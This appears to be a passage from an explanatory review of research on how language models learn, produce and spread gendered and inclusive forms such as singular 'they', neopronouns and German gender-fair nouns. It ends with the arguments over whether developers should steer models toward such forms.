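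This is good evidence that pronouns in training text cause a model's associations. The researchers compared the results with those from retraining on the original text, and ran each version three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results. But the experiment covered only brief stretches early in pretraining, and each test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs. The researchers also replaced all the stereotypical pronouns, which goes well beyond balancing them, and did not include "they", so the experiment cannot show how much text with singular "they" a developer would have to add.

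In another experiment in the study, Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", from the most recent stretch of text. The models learned fewer facts but still did far better than a simple guess, likely in part because they had already learned some of the association from earlier text. This suggests that older pronoun usage could also persist if a developer adds only a small amount of newer writing.

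Speech translation models do not simply choose the form of a word that is more common in their training data. English "I have become a student" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but Italian requires either the masculine "diventato" or the feminine "diventata" for "become". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. They counted both forms of each such word in the training data, and the masculine made up about 70% on average. In the system they examined most closely, 85.5% to 92.1% of the feminine choices, depending on the language, were the rarer form of the word, which a system that followed frequency alone would seldom choose.

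Conti and colleagues conclude that training frequencies alone do not explain gender bias. This is true of single-word frequencies, but the result is compatible with the averaging account. The system also received the speaker's voice as input, and the feminine form was presumably common in the training data when the speaker was a woman. Like a date in a prompt, the voice changes which examples count most. It is a poor guide to how somebody wants to be described, and the researchers do not recommend relying on it.

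The masculine default was more visible in a second type of system, which made less use of the speaker's voice. It chose the right form for 39% to 50% of the feminine words and 73% to 77% of the masculine ones, compared with 77% to 81% and 91% to 94% for the main system.

The researchers also blocked the audio and measured the probabilities that the part of the system that writes the translation assigned without it. In the main system, masculine forms received 74% to 81% of the probability, more than their 68% to 71% share of the training data. In the second type, they received 63% to 64%, less than their 68% to 72% share. Both types learned from the same collection of recordings and translations, so the training text alone cannot explain why only the main system exaggerated the masculine majority.

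## What in a model's design makes rare forms harder to learn and produce?

Models trained on the same text can handle inclusive forms differently. The differences could come from how a model splits words into tokens, what it is trained to predict, how its internal parts pass along information about a pronoun through a text, or what its developers do after pretraining. The evidence is strongest for word splitting, which made a neopronoun much harder for small models to use. Word splitting cannot explain the trouble models have with singular "they", because "they" is a single token.

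### Splitting words into tokens

A model processes and produces only the tokens in a fixed vocabulary, which its developers choose before pretraining. Most developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Suppose a sample contains "her" 20 times, "he" 10 times, "item" 6 times and "xem" once.

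| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "her" becomes | "xem" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | h, e, r | x, e, m |
| 1 | h + e | 30 | he, r | x, e, m |
| 2 | he + r | 20 | her | x, e, m |
| 3 | e + m | 7 | her | x, em |

If the vocabulary has room for only three new tokens, "her" becomes a single token and "xem" stays split in two. With more room, the algorithm would finish building "item" before it joined "x" to "em".

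In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Her", "him" and "his" are single tokens, but "xem" is split into "x" and "em", and "thon" into "th" and "on". The forms of nine neopronouns average 1.87 tokens, compared with 1.20 for the forms of "he" and "she", of which only "himself" and "herself" have two.

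A word split into several tokens can be as probable as a single-token word if the model has learned the sequence well. The probability of "xem", for example, is P(x) × P(em | x). The sequence is harder to learn, however, because "em" also occurs in unrelated words, and the model starts from the same list of numbers for "em" in all of them. It has to learn from context that "x" and "em" together behave like "her".

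### Grammar errors and whole-word tokens

Ovalle and colleagues tested four Pythia models on items that state a person's pronouns and leave a gap for a pronoun. They measured how often each model chose the right pronoun, how often it preferred a wrong form (as in "Hers went to the store"), and how often it preferred a stray determiner before the pronoun (as in "asked the xem"). The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, chose the right pronoun for 96.8% of the "he" items and 0.7% of the "xe" items. With "xe" it preferred a wrong form 78.6% of the time and a stray determiner 85.0% of the time. A model twenty times larger did no better with "xe".

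These error rates are close to what guessing would produce. A pronoun has five forms, so a random choice would be wrong 80% of the time, and the determiner test included at least five wrong versions for one right one. The models had apparently learned almost nothing about the grammar of "xe". Models that made more grammar errors on a pronoun also tended to misgender more, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.63 between accuracy and grammar errors. The grammar errors may not cause the misgendering, since rarity could cause both.

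Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They gave each form of "xe" its own token and trained the models further on Wikipedia biographies in which "xe" replaced some of the "he" and "she" pronouns. They trained other copies of the models on the same texts but kept the split tokens. Some runs adjusted the whole model, while others adjusted only the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The table shows the smallest model's results when "xe" replaced 10% of the pronouns.

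| Tokens for "xe" | What training adjusted | Right pronoun, "xe" | Stray determiner, "xe" | Wrong form, "xe" | Right pronoun, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Nothing (original model) | 0.7% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 96.8% |
| Split | Whole model | 14.5% | 89.5% | 60.0% | 89.6% |
| Whole | Whole model | 37.8% | 27.0% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| Split | Token representations | 16.8% | 65.4% | 70.5% | 86.5% |
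| Whole | Token representations | 53.6% | 34.8% | 60.5% | 85.0% |

With identical text, using whole tokens raised accuracy on "xe" by 23 percentage points in one comparison and 37 in the other. The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement, from 14.1% to 58.4%, but this also includes the effect of training a different part of the model.

Adding the new tokens only partly corrected the models' grammar. The models mostly stopped putting "the" before "xe", but still preferred the wrong form more than half the time. Starting the new tokens closer to "he" and "she" gave lower accuracy than starting them at random (43.0% instead of 53.6% when training adjusted only the token representations), even though it might have passed on some grammar. The new tokens may have begun too similar to the pronouns the model had to distinguish them from.

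More text with "xe" did not make up for splitting the pronoun into several tokens. When the whole model was trained with split tokens, raising the share of "xe" among the pronouns from 10% to 50% left accuracy between 10% and 15%. But the model was very small and its extra training was short. A large model trained on frequent examples of "xem" throughout pretraining might learn it despite the split.

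Other results suggest that models can overcome splitting. Pythia's vocabulary splits "thon" into two pieces, yet the models tested by Hossain and colleagues got it right more often than any other neopronoun, although some of those models used other vocabularies. In the test by Tang et al., GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always used a stated neopronoun correctly, and earlier models from both companies used byte-pair encoding.

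### Filling gaps or predicting the next word

BERT-type models learn by filling in hidden words, while the models behind chatbots learn by predicting the next token. Most comparisons of the two are unfair because the models also differ in size and training data. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same text with the same recipe. Their Ettin suite has matched pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

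Each model chose a masculine, feminine or neutral pronoun for Winogender sentences, which refer to people by their occupations. The gap-filling models chose neutral pronouns much more often than the models that predict the next word. Both kinds favoured masculine pronouns, the next-word models slightly more strongly. Larger models of both kinds tended to choose feminine pronouns more often.

Weller and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. The training text cannot be the cause, because both models in each pair learned from the same text. But the two kinds of model also differ in whether they can use later words, and the test scored them differently. Gap-filling models predicted the pronoun directly, whereas for next-word models the researchers compared the perplexity of complete sentences, which also includes the pronoun's effect on every later word. Part of the difference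 could therefore come from the scoring, but it is hard to judge how much because the paper charts each pronoun's share without giving exact figures.

Neither training objective made neutral pronouns harder to interpret than masculine ones. The largest gap-filling model correctly identified whom the pronoun referred to 71.2% of the time with neutral pronouns and 66.2% with masculine ones. The matching next-word model scored 57.9% and 55.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If the objective matters, it seems to affect which pronouns a model produces more than which ones it can interpret.

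### How a stated pronoun reaches the gap

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* examined the internal workings of ten instruction-tuned models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, to find out how they get from reading a person's pronoun to using it. The texts came from RUFF, the dataset in which a second person's pronoun can distract a model. For example, a text might call a plumber "they" and then a customer "she". When asked for the plumber's pronoun, a model answers "they" if it uses the one stated for the plumber, "she" if it copies the most recent one, and "he" if it follows the stereotype for plumbers.

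The researchers searched for each of these influences in the models' internal state. They ran a model on two texts with different pronouns, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In the six models they searched most thoroughly, copying the part that best matched each influence produced the predicted answer in 60% to 100% of cases. All three kinds of information were therefore present and could determine the answer. The models represented the latest pronoun largely separately, but their representations of the stated and stereotyped pronouns overlapped.

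To estimate how the influences combine, the researchers fitted a formula that gives each possible pronoun a score:

score = w₁ × [it is the stated pronoun] + w₂ × [it is the latest pronoun] + w₃ × [it is the stereotyped pronoun]

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Each pronoun's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. With invented weights of 1, 1.5 and 1, the model would produce "she" 45% of the time and "they" and "he" 27% each.

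The fitted formula's probabilities closely matched the models', with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as predicting 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, which overstates the match. A formula that used only the stated pronoun still scored at least 0.86 for nine of the ten models.

The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes, because removing those two terms together from the formula usually worsened the match most. This comparison is uneven because the formula has separate recency and stereotype weights for "he", "she" and "they", but only one weight for the stated pronoun. Removing the recency and stereotype terms therefore also removes the formula's only way of representing a general preference for "he".

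Switching off parts of a model gives more direct evidence. Each layer contains attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens. The researchers identified the heads that carried the right person's pronoun and disabled them. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, disabling 11 heads cut accuracy from 94% to 16%. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, disabling 29 cut it from 88% to 30%. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, disabling the identified heads lowered accuracy only from 100% to 96%.

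Heads that copied the latest pronoun were usually more spread out, but in the same Qwen model, disabling just one of them raised accuracy on another set of texts from 46% to 90%. Each test used only 50 texts, so the percentages are rough, but the largest changes are far too big to be noise.

The study proposes that the same small group of attention heads carries both stated and stereotyped pronouns. If so, disabling those heads to remove a stereotyped "he" would also damage the model's use of a stated "they". The experiment does not quite establish this, because the person in the published example is a technician called "he", so the stated pronoun matches the stereotype.

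The copying mechanism worked badly for "they" in some models but not in others. The table shows accuracy for each stated pronoun, first when the text mentions one person and then when it also mentions a second person who uses a different pronoun.

| Model | "he", one person | "they", one person | "he", two people | "they", two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 78.4% | 15.1% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
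| OLMo 2 7B | 98.2% | 30.7% | 98.8% | 4.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.2% | 80.7% | 41.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.4% | 13.3% | 90.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.4% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.6% | 100.0% | 33.3% | 97.0% |

The small OLMo and Qwen models show clear conservativity, but the largest models in both families show little or none. A preference for "they", whatever the text stated, probably inflated Llama's 97.0%. When the text mentioned two people, Llama was right only a third of the time with "he". The prompt also asked which pronoun to use, and Gao and Kreiss found that such wording makes "they" more likely. The study left out neopronouns because they are split into several tokens, so how models process them is still unknown.

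### Before and after post-training

There is little direct evidence that post-training makes models use more neutral forms. Chatbots often avoid gender, for instance in stories about animals, but showing that post-training is the cause requires comparing the same model before and after post-training.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the pretrained version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 with the versions after each of three further training stages. These stages trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each version wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations without being told the workers' gender.

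The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage as in the pretrained model, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the pretrained model had written about women 40% of the time, the model would do so about 68% of the time after the third stage. The example answers do not explain this increase well, because they contained only 7.7% more feminine than masculine words and mostly linked the chosen occupations to men.

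Some of the first increase could come from the difference in prompts. The pretrained model continued the opening of a first-person story, whereas the later versions were told to write one. The later versions shared a prompt, but the differences between them are small enough to be chance. The results show that a model's choice between women and men can change after pretraining. They don't show whether it writes more neutrally, because Gadhia and colleagues excluded stories with no identifiable gender from this analysis.

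More preference training might even reduce neutral usage. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model at different points in its training on human ratings. When the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes, it mostly switched to neutral pronouns, although they weren't requested. More training on these ratings had no clear effect on how closely its pronouns followed the gender balance of occupations, but it tended to put all the probability on either "he" or "she" and none on a neutral pronoun.

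In contrast, Watson and colleagues found that the text-davinci version trained on human ratings responded more strongly to a request for inclusive language than the earlier version, though the two may also have differed in other ways. Together with the self-correction result, this suggests that post-trained models can write neutrally when a prompt calls for it, but not that they do so by default.

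Post-training can also affect how a model portrays non-binary and trans people, whichever pronouns it uses, so a developer who counted only pronouns would miss the effect. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, had four Llama and Pythia models continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and". They measured how much more often the text was negative about trans and non-binary people than about women and men. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama, this gap grew from 3.9 percentage points before post-training to 13.1 after training on example answers and then on preferences. It grew in two of the other models and stayed the same in the fourth. Preference training alone narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, so the example answers may have caused much of the increase.

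Reasoning training helped somewhat with tracking pronouns, on average, but Gautam notes that step-by-step thinking makes models without such training worse at it.

### Design or rarity?

Byte-pair encoding splits words that are uncommon in the text sample used to build its vocabulary. A rare pronoun is therefore harder to learn for two reasons, because the model trains on fewer examples of it and those examples are split into pieces. If "xem" became common after a developer had fixed the vocabulary, the tokenizer would still split it into "x" and "em" until the developer added a token.

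In tests by Gautam and colleagues, several models did worse with singular "they", a rarer use of a common word, than with "xe". Changing the training text can be enough to make a model favour singular "they". Bartl and colleagues examined GPT-2 models after further training, with no change to their basic design, on text in which "they" replaced "he" and "she". The models then gave singular "they" a much higher probability than any other pronoun, even after a gendered noun.

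Related models can have opposite defaults, which rarity does not explain. In the mechanistic study, when no pronoun had been stated, OLMo 2 1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, while OLMo 2 7B chose "she" for all but a handful. Llama 3.1 70B chose "they" for about three quarters of the occupations. The OLMo models come from the same developer and presumably learned from similar text, so size, post-training or chance differences between training runs must have contributed to the difference.

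Models seldom write neopronouns unprompted, probably mainly because these forms are rare in training text. Once a text has stated the pronoun, design and scale matter more. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 repeated a stated "they" 13.3% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 85.5%, even though "they" is equally common in the training text of both.

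## Could the habits of models slow change in human language?

Models could plausibly slow the spread of inclusive forms, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do. Brandl and colleagues raised the possibility in 2022. They argued that technologies such as social media have changed how languages develop, and that developers usually don't update a model after publishing it. They wanted to make sure that models would not "become a bottleneck" for gender-neutral pronouns. Their experiments measured only models, so the effect on people was a prediction.

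For the prediction to come true, people have to read text written by models and adopt its wording, including its gendered forms, which carry more social meaning than most words. If later models are then trained on that text, the effect could reinforce itself.

### How much model text people meet

The share of web pages containing text that a model wrote or edited rose from close to zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' error rates. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

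The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. Any effect through web text should therefore be weaker in German, French or Swedish than in English, though the study gives no separate figures for those languages.

People probably read less model text on the web than these figures suggest. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, but 11.6% on the most central ones, such as Wikimedia. Somebody following links at random would spend about 30% of their time on the most central sites, although these hold only about 4% of the pages. The figures also include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited.

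In the invented example, writers choose the newer form half the time, while a model gives it a share of 27.5%. If 24% of the text people read came from such a model, they would meet the newer form in 0.76 × 50% + 0.24 × 27.5% = 44.6% of the possible places. If the model always picked the likelier word, which is the older form, readers would still meet the newer one in 38% of places, because most of the text would reflect how people write.

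Conversations with chatbots are a more concentrated source of model text, since the model writes half of each one. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that over a billion people use language models, most often for help with writing.

### Do people take up its words?

The best evidence comes from words such as "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people did. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, looked for such words in unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. They collected 1,326 episodes (22 million words) of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022.

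Of the 20 AI-associated words that occurred, 14 became more common and 6 less common. Their weighted average rose by about 23%, while the average for a set of synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. The rise in "delve" was not significant on its own, and "realm", another word thought to be typical of chatbots, became significantly rarer.

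Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open. Many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so models may have amplified a trend or only coincided with it. "Align" may have risen because podcast guests were discussing the alignment of AI with human values. Nobody can observe how people on the same podcasts would have spoken without chatbots.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to estimate how word use would have changed without ChatGPT. In 824,634 podcast episodes, they compared the frequency of each word with that of a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more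 common.

Their experiment with 496 people gives the clearest evidence that chatbots can influence people's word choices. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

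The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which word people say a few minutes later. It doesn't show how long the change lasts, and "mug" and "cup" carry no social meaning. People may also pick up fewer of a chatbot's habits in freer conversation. *Mind the Style* (2026) found that users matched a chatbot only in some features of language, with a weak correlation of 0.145 for emotional words.

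Two further results from the podcast data make a slowdown less likely. First, words that ChatGPT avoided did not become rarer in speech. If inclusive forms behave the same way, a model that seldom writes "hen" would not make Swedes say it less, though it would not help spread it either. Second, people can reject a model's wording once they recognise it. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts, after the public came to associate it with chatbots and newer models started using it less.

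### News in 34 languages

Vocabulary has also changed in languages other than English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) collected up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021. He gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each sentence and compared its continuation with the actual second half. He then took the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release.

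Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while a comparison set became 4.5% less common. Their frequency rose in 26 languages, including German (70.8%) and English (25.5%), and fell in eight, including Persian (33.2%) and Japanese (29.9%). The average rise was 9.9% using the top 50 words instead of the top 20.

Juzek calls the results correlational. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, which could explain some of the rises as well as the falls, and some of the words had been slowly becoming more common for years. The study also can't tell whether journalists picked up a word themselves or published a sentence written by a model. It is therefore weaker evidence of uptake than the podcasts, but it shows that model-like vocabulary has become more common in what people read.

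A model's wording can reach print without any change in the writer's own habits. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 essays from 2021 and compared the results with human revisions. The models replaced far more of the writers' words than human editors did, and they changed the essays' meaning more, even when asked only to correct the grammar. If a model changes "they" to "he", the published text becomes more conservative, even if the writer would never choose "he".

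### The missing experiment on gendered forms

Searches found no experiment testing whether writing with an assistant changes people's use of inclusive forms, so this central link appears to be untested. The studies of "delve" and similar words don't show whether it holds for pronouns, because Yakura and colleagues removed very common function words before counting and Juzek's main analysis covered only content words. Neutral role nouns are closer to the words those studies examined, but neither study reports on them.

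In *Just Reading?*, Köser, Kuhn and Sczesny (2015) gave German speakers texts with gender-fair wording, masculine generics or no nouns for people, then looked at the forms the readers used themselves. They report that reading gender-fair language can lead people to use gender-fair forms. It is unknown whether text from a chatbot works as well as text written by people.

Two experiments with writing assistants measured gender stereotypes rather than inclusive forms. In one, *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. Some had no assistant, some had a neutral one, and some had one instructed to favour stereotypical careers. The recommended job matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender in 45% of the essays written without help, 39% of those written with the neutral assistant (not a significant difference)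 and 71% of those written with the biased one. None of the students with the biased assistant reported unusual suggestions. The students did not write anything afterwards without help, so the study did not measure lasting habits.

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested something closer to a pronoun choice. They had 414 people write short stories on a phone, most of them with a keyboard that suggested the next word. For some stories, the keyboard suggested words that fitted a gender stereotype, such as "he" for a doctor, and for others it suggested the opposite. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

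| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Opposite suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |

Suggestions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference, because most people were already writing that way. Suggestions that went against it had a clear effect, but people overrode them more often, and men still outnumbered women even when the keyboard suggested only women.

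If pronouns work the same way, an assistant that suggested "he" for an unknown person would mainly affect writers who would otherwise have chosen "they", and some of them would override it. An assistant that suggested "they" would have more writers to influence but would meet more resistance. The study cannot confirm either prediction, since Baumler and Daumé did not label non-binary characters and found none in a small sample they read.

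### Back into the training data

Text written by models reaches the pool that developers draw on for pretraining, because Common Crawl is a main source. How much of it ends up in a given model's training data depends on how the developer filters and weights the pages.

Training on model text favours common forms only if the model uses them more often than people do. If people use a newer form 30% of the time and the model does too, its text leaves the average unchanged. There is some evidence that models exaggerate the majority. In *Language models and language change*, Trott reviews studies in which post-training made models' output less varied, and essays written with a post-trained assistant resembled each other more than essays written without one. However, only one of the two speech translation systems described earlier exaggerated the masculine majority.

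A simple calculation shows how exaggeration could build up. Suppose a model that has learned a share q for the newer form writes it with this share:

written share = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

A model that learns a 30% share for the newer form uses it 15.5% of the time when writing. The table gives the newer form's share of the training text over three rounds. In each round, a new model learns from text that includes the previous model's writing, while people's own usage stays the same.

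| Share in human writing | Model text in the training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One quarter | 26.4% | 25.3% | 25.1% |
| 30% | All of it | 15.5% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | One quarter | 73.6% | 74.7% | 74.9% |
| 70% | All of it | 84.5% | 96.7% | 99.9% |

With no human text, the minority form disappears almost at once. With three quarters human text, its share settles at 25%, a loss of only five points. The last two rows show that the process favours the more common form, whether old or new. It would hold back an inclusive form that few people use but help one that most people have already adopted, as may be the case for "firefighter".

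The calculation depends on human usage staying the same. "Model collapse" is the loss of variety in models trained on other models' text, and some researchers had expected original human writing to limit it. Yakura and colleagues object that people now pick up words from models, so human language no longer provides an independent check on that loss. If people also picked up pronouns this way, the 30% in the first row would start to fall. No study cited here has measured how repeated training affects gendered forms, and developers can reduce the effect by removing model text from the training data.

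### Slower or faster?

The same chain of influence could speed up change if models use inclusive forms more than people do. As a rough approximation, the yearly effect on human usage is:

effect = uptake × exposure × (model's share − people's share)

Here, exposure is the fraction of the language a person reads or hears that comes from models, and uptake is the fraction of the gap between their own usage and the usage they encounter that people close in a year. Suppose exposure is 25% and uptake is 20%. If people used a form 40% of the time and models used it 20% of the time, the effect would be 0.2 × 0.25 × (20 − 40) = −1 percentage point a year. A form that was otherwise gaining five points a year would gain four. If models instead used it 60% of the time, it would gain six.

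Only the last term can be negative, so the direction of the effect depends on whether models are behind or ahead of people, which varies by form. Models tend to favour neutral role nouns such as "firefighter" when revising, which would speed up their spread. They lag behind people in using singular "they" in animal stories and sometimes remove it from texts about people, which could slow its spread. They use French masculine generics about as often as people do, so the effect there should be small.

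An adapted version of the picture game could directly measure whether people adopt a chatbot's pronouns. The chatbot would refer to an unknown person as "he" for some participants and "they" for others, and a third group would play without a chatbot. Participants would then describe new people on their own, both that day and some weeks later. Models could slow the change if participants who saw "he" used "they" less often than the third group, and could speed it up if those who saw "they" used it more often. Including people who dislike singular "they" would show whether such people ignore the chatbot's wording or react against it.

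Showing an effect on a whole population would be harder. "Delve" was useful to researchers partly because nothing else was likely to make people say it, whereas laws, style guides and public arguments all affect inclusive forms. Researchers could try to separate the influence of models from these by tracking several forms in the same podcasts before and after 2022. If models are influencing speakers, forms that models use more than people do should have gained on forms that models use less than people do. A general shift in attitudes toward inclusive language would be more likely to move both groups of forms in the same direction.

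## Should developers move models toward inclusive language?

Some people want developers to move models toward inclusive language because older forms exclude or misgender people. Others want models to follow majority usage or official rules, and a third group would leave the choice to the user or to the person described. The three positions often lead to the same wording. They conflict most when nobody has stated a preference and the language has no form that everyone accepts.

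### Preventing harm

*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 19 non-binary people familiar with AI. The respondents tried programs for three tasks: recognising names, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and translating. For each task, more than 84% could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. Misgendering was a common concern in all three, and respondents considered the possible harms most severe in translation.

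Some of their examples describe harms beyond offence. A program that fills in leases could write "he" or "she" for a tenant who uses "they", and the tenant would then have to sign a document that misgenders them. If a medical translation uses masculine terms for a patient, staff might not ask about pregnancy. Grading software could mark singular "they" as an error.

The survey shows which harms informed people can foresee, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. All but two respondents were white, most lived in the United States, and the researchers ran the survey partly to test their questions. They avoided leading questions, but most people can name a possible harm when asked for one. They cite research on other technologies for the effect of misgendering on mental health, so it remains uncertain how much being misgendered by a chatbot hurts people.

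The evidence that masculine generics exclude women is stronger, because it comes from experiments in which readers of these forms thought of men more readily. It supports using neutral nouns and paired forms but has little bearing on neopronouns.

Dev and colleagues warn against treating non-binary people as a single third category, and do not propose that models call all of them "they". They point out that some non-binary people use "he", "she", a neopronoun or no pronoun at all. They also want non-binary people to help build language technology, and anyone it harms to be able to ask a human to step in. Their position therefore requires models that can follow many different preferences, which a new default alone would not provide.

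### Following established usage

An argument for established usage comes from Cottbus, a city in eastern Germany, where the city council voted in June 2026 to ban the gender star, colon and underscore from its official language. The far-right party AfD and a local group proposed the ban. Ellerton (2026) reports in *Cottbus Mayor Aims to End an Absolute Gender Ban* that they argued official language should follow the official spelling rules and be as easy as possible for all citizens to read. Their motion allowed masculine generics and neutral nouns. The council dropped the ban in July after the mayor objected, according to the Lausitzer Rundschau's *Gender-Streit in Cottbus* (2026).

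Readability is a weak argument against inclusive language for most readers. The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" slowed students' reading by a few hundredths of a second, and inclusive wording would change about one word in a hundred in German press texts. But students are practised readers, and the reading experiments did not test people who read with difficulty or are still learning the language. The argument could be stronger for those groups.

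The argument from official rules is stronger, but it covers fewer cases than its supporters suggest. A model that must produce officially correct German should not use the gender star, but the rules do not apply to private letters or company websites. English has no authority that sets such rules, and the American Psychological Association's manual recommends singular "they".

Following majority usage can also mean moving a model toward inclusive forms, if the model lags behind current usage. But the same principle would rule out the gender star in most German texts, because most journalists do not use it.

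Public opinion is harder to apply because attitudes differ by form and by sentence. People who reject "they" for somebody called Sophia may accept "somebody left their umbrella". Germans who reject "Schüler\*innen" may accept "Schülerinnen und Schüler". A developer could not choose between these forms using a poll that asks only whether people like "gender-neutral language".

Majority opinion also leaves out how strongly people are affected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a form mildly irritates nine readers in ten, while the tenth feels excluded without it. A developer who simply adds up the harms would use the form only if exclusion is more than nine times as bad as irritation. Much of the dispute is about that ratio, which neither the survey nor the reading experiments measured.

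### Leaving the choice to people

The Cottbus mayor, Tobias Schick, objected for a different kind of reason. The ban would also have applied to volunteers on the council and its advisory committees, and Schick said he had no authority to dictate how they speak or write. Ellerton reports this as an argument about city government, but it applies equally well to writing assistants, since it is hard to see why a software company should choose people's words if a mayor should not.

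Sitaram and colleagues followed this principle when they told GPT-4o to use the gender star only if the user had already used it. The principle also applies to older forms, so a proofreader should leave "fireman" unchanged in a novelist's story set in 1950.

The question is difficult because two people can have a say in how a sentence is worded. Suppose a user writes "he" about a colleague, Jay, who uses "they". The user is responsible for the text, but it misgenders Jay. A model could leave the wording alone and mention the mismatch, so the user can correct it if it was a mistake. If the user then insists on "he", the model has to follow either the user's preference or Jay's. Someone mainly concerned with harm would choose Jay's, while someone mainly concerned with an author's freedom would choose the user's.

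A person may also want a stated pronoun used only in some settings, and honouring the preference means keeping to those settings. Dev and colleagues note that a non-binary person who is not publicly out may accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere. A chatbot that remembered "they" from a private conversation and put it in a work email could out that person. In the survey, 31.6% of respondents used more than one set of pronouns.

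### Two cases

The table applies each position to an email about Sam, who uses "they", and to a general sentence about a doctor.

| Position | "Sam uses they/them. Sam forgot ___ laptop." | "A doctor should wash ___ hands." |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | "their" | "their", or a plural sentence |
| Follow established usage | "their", or a wording without a pronoun | "their", "his or her", or a plural sentence |
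| Let people choose | "their" | The author's wording when editing, but no answer when writing a new text |

The positions nearly agree about Sam. The email says Sam uses "they", so "he" would be a mistake about Sam as well as a choice of style. People who follow established usage might still object that many English speakers dislike "they" for a named person. If Sam used "xe", which most people never write, the model could compromise by repeating Sam's name. That would avoid misgendering Sam, but it would sound clumsy in a long text, and Sam might notice that the model never uses the pronoun.

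The sentence about the doctor is also easy to reword in English. "Doctors should wash their hands" means almost the same thing, and none of the three groups would find much to object to in it. The noun "doctor" is already neutral, so only the pronoun was in dispute.

In German, the conflict comes from the noun itself. "Der Arzt" (the doctor) and its plural "die Ärzte" are masculine. The pair "Ärztinnen und Ärzte" leaves out non-binary people, and "Ärzt\*innen" breaks the official spelling rules. A neutral phrase such as "das ärztliche Personal" (the medical staff) would satisfy most people, but it does not fit every sentence because it refers to a group and can include people who are not doctors. A developer whose model writes German therefore has to choose a form that some people object to fairly often.

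Some model outputs are errors under all three positions. In *ProText*, for example, GPT-4o changed "salesperson" to "salesman" without being asked. The new word was no more correct, it went against the author's choice, and it made the text less inclusive. Developers could fix such errors without first settling what the default should be.

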